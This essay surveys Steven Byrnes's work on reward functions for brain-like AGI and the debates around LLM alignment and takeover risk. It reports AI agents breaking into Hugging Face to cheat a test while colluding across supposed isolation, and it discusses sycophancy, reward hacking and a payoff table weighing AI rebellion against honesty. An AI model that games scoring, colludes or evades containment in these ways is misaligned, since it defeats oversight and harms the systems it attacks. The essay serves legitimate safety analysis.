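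Some animal behaviour fits the idea. In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) shut a rat in a narrow tube, and its cagemate learned to open the door. The free rats kept opening it even when the trapped rat was released into a separate space. Other researchers have suggested that the rats mainly wanted company, so the experiment doesn't settle what motivated them. Liu and colleagues (2025), whom Byrnes cites on loneliness, found cells in the mouse hypothalamus that respond to isolation and reunion, which is evidence that the hypothalamus contains social drives. But nobody has yet identified the sympathy circuit Byrnes proposes.

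In an AGI, Sympathy Reward alone could be disastrous. The most efficient way to maximise pleasure might be to strap everyone to a table and keep them on heroin, or to replace humanity with something that feels more pleasure per unit of energy.

An AGI might also sympathise with the wrong things. If its idea of a person is too narrow, it could care about people as little as most people care about bacteria, and if too broad, it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Later work by Bartal's group suggests that sympathy depends heavily on experience, since rats that had grown up with a different strain freed strangers of that strain but not strangers of their own strain. Byrnes adds that people often avoid thinking about suffering because the thought hurts, so a drive that makes them care also gives them a reason to ignore it. A commenter on the July post suggested that an AGI might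 care about everyone but much less about people who are distant from it geographically or ideologically.

### Approval Reward

When the other person is thinking about the observer, the same circuit produces what Byrnes calls Approval Reward. A child who tells a joke and sees her friends laugh gets a reward from their pleasure in her. Later, imagining their reaction feels good, and in time she takes pride in being funny even when nobody is there. Byrnes thinks pride in being honest or helpful develops similarly. He hopes this pride would hold back the ruthless pursuit of pleasure, because it concerns what kind of agent one is now.

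Brain imaging supports the idea that approval is rewarding. In *Processing of Social and Monetary Rewards in the Human Striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) gave people money in one task and showed them flattering descriptions of themselves, supposedly written by strangers, in another. The money and the praise activated overlapping parts of the striatum. The result doesn't show that the drive for approval is innate, or that it comes from the same circuit as sympathy.

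An AGI that wanted approval could get it by flattering people, lying to them or, if it became powerful enough, altering their brains so that they adored it. Byrnes has also worried that people behave well partly because they might get caught, which an AGI far more powerful than everyone around it would not have to fear. But he notices that he dislikes telling even lies that nobody would mind, and doesn't much mind annoying people when he is sure he is right. He takes this as a sign that pride in honesty can be separate from fear of exposure. One unusually scrupulous person's introspection is weak evidence for how a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person or group, would behave.

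To build these drives, developers would first need to identify the AGI's concepts of human emotions. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI watch many videos of people, then finding and labelling those concepts. Ordinary face and speech detectors could signal to the reward function that a person was present. Watching videos could produce Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward would require the AGI to talk with people who reacted to it. Unlike parents of teenagers, developers could choose whose approval counted.

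Leaving out spite may be harder than it sounds, because sympathy depends on briefly simulating another person's feelings, and an AGI that lacked a major human emotion might not simulate them properly. Byrnes suggests that such an AGI may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) doubts that developers need to copy human drives so closely. He argues that an AI's motives can be quite alien as long as they together produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He concedes that an AI with long-term goals could still find a harmful plan that its other motives permit. Byrnes also says he would be surprised if the best solution copied biology, but he works from the human example mainly because he has nothing better.

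### Could people raise an AGI well?

Some people hope that raising an AGI with kindness and good examples would make it kind. Byrnes became sceptical of this through his work on *Heritability: Five Battles* (2025). Studies of twins and adopted children show that growing up in the same home makes siblings only slightly more alike in adult personality, while their genes matter a great deal. This fits his model, because people keep learning after they leave home, and their innate drives keep rewarding some habits and not others. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning, so if its reward function favoured ruthlessness, he would expect the effects of a gentle "childhood" to wear off.

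Twin studies are good evidence about ordinary families but less informative about AGI, because they compare broadly similar homes, whereas developers could give an AGI experiences unlike any child's. Developers could also change its reward function partway through or limit what it learns afterwards. Byrnes himself says that culture matters. The studies count against relying on upbringing alone, but they don't show how much a designed training environment could achieve.

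### The disagreeable nerd

In the July 2026 post, Byrnes imagines that a team has already built a powerful and ruthless brain-like AGI and asks him what reward function to use instead. He assumes that other groups will catch up within a year or two, perhaps months, partly because nearly everyone working towards brain-like AGI, including Astera, believes in publishing promptly. He also assumes that efforts to pause AI have failed. A good plan must therefore give the AGI motives that programmers know how to install, quickly protect the world from other people's superintelligences, and sound reasonable enough for a sceptical team to follow.

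Byrnes's favourite candidate is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would study the situation and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it. To produce one, he would use an indirect effect that he thinks he sees in himself. People who love wine tend to admire other wine lovers, and may then come to take pride in being connoisseurs. Similarly, an AGI that hated confusion and loved understanding might come to admire clear and honest thinkers and take pride in being one. He prefers this to rewarding the AGI whenever a chosen person approves of it, because an AGI trained on approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest.

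Byrnes says of this proposal, "I hate it and expect it to fail". People might ignore the AGI's advice, especially if it recommended something drastic. But he thinks the alternatives are worse. An AGI that acted on its own conclusions would need an almost perfect sense of what is good, and a merely helpful assistant would tend to tell people what they wanted to hear. He also rejects debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, because ruthless debaters would share an interest in escaping. Scanning and emulating a human brain would take too long at that stage, although he strongly supports mapping the brain's wiring (connectomics) before anyone builds AGI.

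The longest challenge in the comments on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* drew on a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to make AIs averse to risk. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world, so people could buy its help cheaply, even with alignment research. Byrnes replied with a case in which people ask a superintelligence how to stop a rival company from releasing a dangerous AI. It can rebel, with a 50% chance of success. It can give pleasing but useless advice, collect $500, and later perish when the rival AI takes over. Or it can give honest advice, which people may reject, in which case it goes unpaid and still perishes.

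In this example, perishing unpaid is worth 0 to the AI and surviving with $500 is worth 1. Ruling the universe is also worth 1, because a very risk-averse AI would value it hardly more than surviving with $500. The numbers in the table are illustrative, except for the 50%.

| Value of $500 followed by catastrophe | Chance that people accept honest advice | Rebel | Please | Be honest | Best option for the AI |
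|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Please |
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Be honest |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Rebel |

An AI that cares a lot about the $500 won't rebel, but it won't risk the money by being honest either. However much the AI values the money, honesty can be a better option for it than rebellion only if people are more than 50% likely to take its advice, and Byrnes is pessimistic about that.

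The commenter agreed that this was a real flaw, but suggested that people could avoid it by letting the AI act without their approval. Byrnes answered that an AI free to act could take whatever it wanted, so people's payments would mean nothing to it. The commenter disagreed, arguing that such an AI would value a fixed payment just as much however rich it became. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the AI would need anyone else to pay it.

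Byrnes planned to study personality next, hoping to learn how innate drives of different strengths produce truth-seekers or flatterers. Another commenter warned that there might be little to find, since research linking personality to genes and brain circuits is sparse and scattered. The July post also asks readers not to start their own brain-like AGI projects in the hope of being more careful than everyone else. Byrnes says that many existing efforts, including Astera's, began that way, and that their spread has only made matters worse. In the 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, he repeated his account of the threat with only "minor updates", including his belief that the cortex's learning algorithm is more powerful than LLMs.

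## Is brain-like AGI still the right thing to prepare for?

Byrnes's work on reward functions will matter most if somebody discovers a learning algorithm more powerful than LLMs. He expects this to happen, and in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he wrote that superintelligence of this kind was roughly 5 to 25 years away, or between about 2030 and 2050. He also expects little warning, because a small team could make the discovery and the new kind of AI might go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* (2026), the podcaster Liron Shapira pressed him for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and he reluctantly said 90%.

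His earlier grounds date from 2021. Some researchers compare the development of AGI to evolution, with a huge automated search eventually producing something like a brain. Byrnes thinks people will write the learning algorithm themselves, and the machine will then do what a brain does after birth. The two comparisons imply very different amounts of computing. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, put the total for evolution at about 10⁴¹ operations. For one lifetime, suppose that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a person needs 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, to become an expert:

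10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴

Companies have already trained LLMs with more computing than the lifetime estimate. If a lifetime is the right guide, building AGI requires a new idea rather than more chips, and limits on chip sales wouldn't stop a small team that had the idea. The estimate is rough because nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and a first working version might be a thousand times less efficient than a brain. Even then, it would need far less computing than the evolution estimate.

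### What do LLMs learn from people?

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says that companies commonly base their safety work on the assumption that LLMs "might scale to AGI". It also lists company leaders who expect fully automated AI research or superintelligence at dates from mid-2027 to 2035.

Byrnes explained why he doubted this in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026). Imitative learning means learning to output what humans would output. LLMs do this when they learn to predict ordinary text, and again when they train on worked examples by experts. Developers then add reinforcement learning (RL) in which the model attempts a problem and a program automatically checks the result, rewarding the model if, for example, its code passes the tests.

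Text gives the model something to learn from at every word, whereas a long attempt at a problem may produce only one verdict, right or wrong. Byrnes estimates that even if RL took half the computing, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Suppose random text has 1 chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of solving a problem, imitative learning raises that to 1 in 1,000, and RL raises it to 90%. Counting each doubling of the odds of success as one bit:

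| Stage | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative learning | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.001 | log₂(10⁹⁷) ≈ 322 |
| RL | 0.001 | 0.9 | log₂(900) ≈ 10 |

Here "odds" means the probability of success. Byrnes accepts that the last 10 bits determine whether a model is useless or reliable.

Some experiments support him. In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that when a model could solve a problem after RL, the same model without RL usually could too, if given up to about 1,000 attempts. But *ProRL*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, reported problems that models solved only after RL, no matter how many times they tried before. Byrnes suspects that those problems had many steps. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes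 the task about 36% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step. He warns that all these experiments used older, openly available models.

He also points out that LLMs still reason in mostly readable language. Their reward generally depends on the answer, not on whether the reasoning is readable, so heavy RL ought to turn the reasoning into gibberish. One reader objected that a mathematician's notes can be readable even when her insight came from thoughts she couldn't put into words. Byrnes replied that RL may well have added some new ideas, but it can't have transformed the model completely while leaving its reasoning so easy to follow.

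The more damaging objection is that some bits matter far more than others. Almost none of the facts a model learns from text, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, affect whether it is dangerous. The commenter who raised this objection said that a model's goals and reasoning methods, which might take up very little information, are "where ~100% of the meat is". Byrnes answered that goals come partly from text. A model trained on enough stories will continue "I'm cold" with someone putting on a coat, and once it can use tools, that prediction can become an action. Still, counting bits can't show which kind of training did more to shape a model's goals.

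*RL in Name Only* (2025) further blurs the distinction by arguing that the usual mathematical description of this training makes the problem so simple that it hardly needs RL methods. But whatever the training is called, it strengthens behaviour that scored well, so it can still teach a model to exploit the checker.

### Famous proofs and a break-in

Byrnes concludes that LLMs will do best where they have both plenty of human work to learn from and a way to check answers automatically. He told Shapira that he regretted saying LLMs would "plateau", since chess programs also keep improving without becoming good at everything else. He admitted how much LLMs can now do would have surprised him. But he still thinks that people, especially over long periods, can figure out some things that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever".

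Mathematics seems a good place to test this. Byrnes's standard is the progress people made over about 200 years, from the beginnings of number theory to the Langlands programme, a vast set of conjectures connecting number theory to other fields. He thinks RL could in principle build knowledge on that scale, because DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human ideas about chess and Go after 72-hour training runs. He says LLMs absorb what people have built, and RL then adjusts it slightly. In July he argued that mathematicians could fit the recent LLM results into concepts they already had. He was thinking mainly of a result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly the same distance apart.

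A later report concerned a much more famous problem, whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. According to *anaguma's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum thread started in 2024, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI researchers had told him that one of their internal models had produced a proof that they can, under a smooth external force. If the proof is correct, it settles one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent a year on the problem with the help of AI and had released computer-checked proofs of related results. They had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Buckmaster worried that OpenAI had trained the model on them, which would mean the model started with a good deal of unpublished human work.

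Results like these are strong evidence against the view that LLMs can only repeat what people already know, but weaker evidence against Byrnes's narrower claim. He would expect LLMs to do best in mathematics, which has centuries of written work and software that rejects any false step, and proving a famous conjecture is different from inventing a new branch of mathematics. But he says it is "tricky" to turn the limit he proposes into concrete predictions. If LLMs can solve a problem that had defeated experts for generations without exceeding this limit, he needs to say much more clearly what would exceed it.

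The ability to run a business is a less clear-cut test of Byrnes's view. In January 2026 he said LLMs fell "comically short" of being able to run a company. By the summer, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026), an essay marking a year since the book of the same name, swarms of LLM agents were acquiring resources, debating plans and choosing leaders. That makes "comically" hard to defend as a description of how far short agents fall when they work together, but it doesn't show that they could build a business over ten years, keeping customers without anyone to rescue them from bad decisions.

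In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, partly to cheat on the test. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with each other and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

In August Byrnes explained this kind of behaviour in *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment*. He matched each kind of training with the bad behaviour he would expect from it:

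| What the training rewards | Typical bad behaviour | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Human vices, such as jealousy and spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot urging a journalist to leave his wife in 2023 |
| Approval from people | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Passing an automatic check | Pursuing the literal goal by any means | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Approval from another AI | Trickery when the judge is out of its depth | Models that pass off poor work as good |

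The break-in fits the third row well, but Byrnes inferred the cause from the behaviour, and he says LLM alignment is not his main area of expertise. Yudkowsky and his co-authors report that the agents also pressured one another and sometimes sacrificed themselves. That seems more like human behaviour than like maximising a score, so imitation may have shaped how the agents organised the attack. Byrnes allows for such mixtures of imitation and score-seeking.

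He agrees in the comments that imitation is safer than RL, but says it won't produce superhuman abilities. He says companies relied mostly on imitation until mid-2024 and have since added more and more RL to make their models more capable. He expects this to weaken whatever decency the models learned from human text. If a comparatively small amount of RL can already cause break-ins, then LLMs may become dangerous in much the way he expects of brain-like AGI, and he was wrong in his December review to leave his priorities almost unchanged. The same conclusion follows more quickly if the amount of RL is small only in bits and has a large effect on the models' goals.

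### Could LLMs become the dangerous kind of AGI?

Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, thinks dangerous AI is most likely to come from adding parts to LLMs. In *My research agenda and work*, he looks at how developers might give LLMs continual learning and better control over their own thinking. He expects such systems to be the first that are "competent and agentic enough to control the future". He grants that brain-like AGI "could overtake" his scenario if LLMs turn out to have deep limitations.

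Byrnes doubts that developers can give LLMs the kind of continual learning that matters. An LLM could work on a problem for a week and then train on its conclusions, but some of those would be wrong. The model would learn the mistakes and build on them, and he expects it to get worse in the long run. A reader suggested having a million copies of a model each gather a week of experience, then training the successor on all of it, much as people pass knowledge on through generations rather than within one endless life. Byrnes thinks this would fail for the same reason. It might work where experiments or proof-checking software could remove the errors first, which covers a lot of science and engineering.

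The forecasts differ in timing too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI automates coding and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. They found that by February 2026 measurable progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the final stage would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before accounting for slower growth in computing and staff. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but that they also might not.

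Both forecasts could come true before the earliest date in Byrnes's range. They could also bring his scenario forward, since AIs much better than people at research might find the brain-like algorithm themselves. Byrnes wants far more work on the dangers of LLMs, but he leans towards thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity, and he is confident that they couldn't go on to colonise the galaxy. He keeps working on brain-like AGI because he considers it more dangerous, more likely to cause a catastrophe and more neglected. Neglect is the strongest of these reasons, because it holds even if his forecast is probably wrong. It can make sense for a few people to prepare for a less likely disaster when thousands are working on the likelier one.

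### Is AI easy to control?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose disagree with Byrnes about how dangerous AI is. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They call AI a "white box" because developers can inspect and change every number in a neural network and test it in any situation they like, which no parent or employer can do with a person. They add that the brain's innate reward system gives most people empathy, even though its tools are much cruder than those developers have.

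Byrnes replied that seeing the numbers is very different from understanding them. He agreed that the brain shows a solution exists, but said nobody has written down the reward function that produces a kind person. He added that controllable AI would not make the world safe from people who chose to build another kind. His main complaint was that Pope and Belrose had drawn conclusions about future AI in general from the way companies train LLMs. He asked whether everyone could agree in advance to set the essay aside if powerful AI turned out to learn differently.

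That was a fair request, but it means his reply leaves open that Pope and Belrose might be right about LLMs. Shapira, usually a pessimist, told Byrnes that coding agents had made him slightly more hopeful, since they could do hours of work and then stop and wait for the next instruction. He said this several months before the break-in at Hugging Face. An AI that usually obeys may still be dangerous if it cheats under pressure and thousands of copies can cooperate.

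In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), Byrnes argued that building abilities through RL produces ruthlessness by default, because RL strengthens whatever raises the score, including lies and theft. He regards people as an exception because they have social instincts, and LLMs as another because they imitate people. But these are the two most generally capable kinds of mind anyone has seen. His examples of ruthlessness come from much narrower systems, such as programs that exploit loopholes in games, and applying them to a mind that understands what people want is a large extrapolation.

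Some of Byrnes's readers think an LLM trained with RL might keep human-like goals while becoming better at pursuing them. The commenter who had objected to counting bits imagined several outcomes, from a ruthless agent with a few leftover human habits to "a really gung-ho human with some ruthless efficiency-maxxing instincts". Byrnes called this a "very reasonable" view of LLM alignment. It is less reassuring about an AGI that learns from scratch, which would have no human-like character for RL to preserve. Byrnes says that people also respond constantly to the pressure of rewards, and that this is easy to miss only because most of those rewards come from inside the brain. If so, the outcome depends on the reward function, and he still has to show that most reward functions programmers would try are bad.

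### Byrnes and his employer

Astera is trying to build the kind of AI that Byrnes fears. McCaleb argues that brain-like AI would be safer because people would find it easier to understand. Byrnes answers that interpretability, the study of what a system's internal activity means, would not keep up with a huge, constantly changing model of the world. If researchers spent a month finding the pattern that stands for "the operator", the AGI might by then have met new people, learned about the company's ownership and split the idea into three. An ordinary LLM's internal connections at least stay the same while researchers study it.

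McCaleb may have a point about some designs. The hierarchical models that Dileep George's team is developing could separate broad plans from small movements, which might make them easier to interpret than an LLM. But seeing an AGI's plan is a real advantage only if someone can tell what the steps are for, and that may be hard because the system would learn its own unlabeled variables.

Byrnes had already debated George in July 2024, when George was at DeepMind. In *Response to Dileep George*, Byrnes agreed with much of what George had said about AGI in a podcast interview. Both doubted that LLMs would lead to AGI and expected the brain to offer better ideas. George thought researchers could deal with safety as they learned what the new systems were like. Byrnes replied that some safety work has to start long beforehand, especially work on what goals an AGI should have, because there may be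 too little time for it between the first convincing prototype and a system too powerful to correct. Byrnes had made a similar argument in response to Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded Numenta with George.

George's approach works well for most technology, and people can test a safety method much better once they have something to test it on. But the approach depends on the prototype staying weak for long enough. If Byrnes is right about the two years, researchers who started only after seeing the prototype would have to solve the reward function problem faster than anyone has solved a comparable problem.

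The same uncertainty affects Astera's plan to publish what it finds. Open publication would let safety researchers examine a new algorithm early and make it harder for one secretive company to gain a decisive lead. But if the algorithm ran on modest hardware, publication would also make it available to every group willing to skip the precautions, and this couldn't be undone. Byrnes would rather people studied the innate circuits behind human kindness before they worked out how the cortex learns. If Astera's AI team worked out the cortex first, it could well bring the danger closer even without building a dangerous system. The institute's old promise to consider safety before releasing code would help only if someone were willing to withhold the result that McCaleb has pledged over $1 billion to find.
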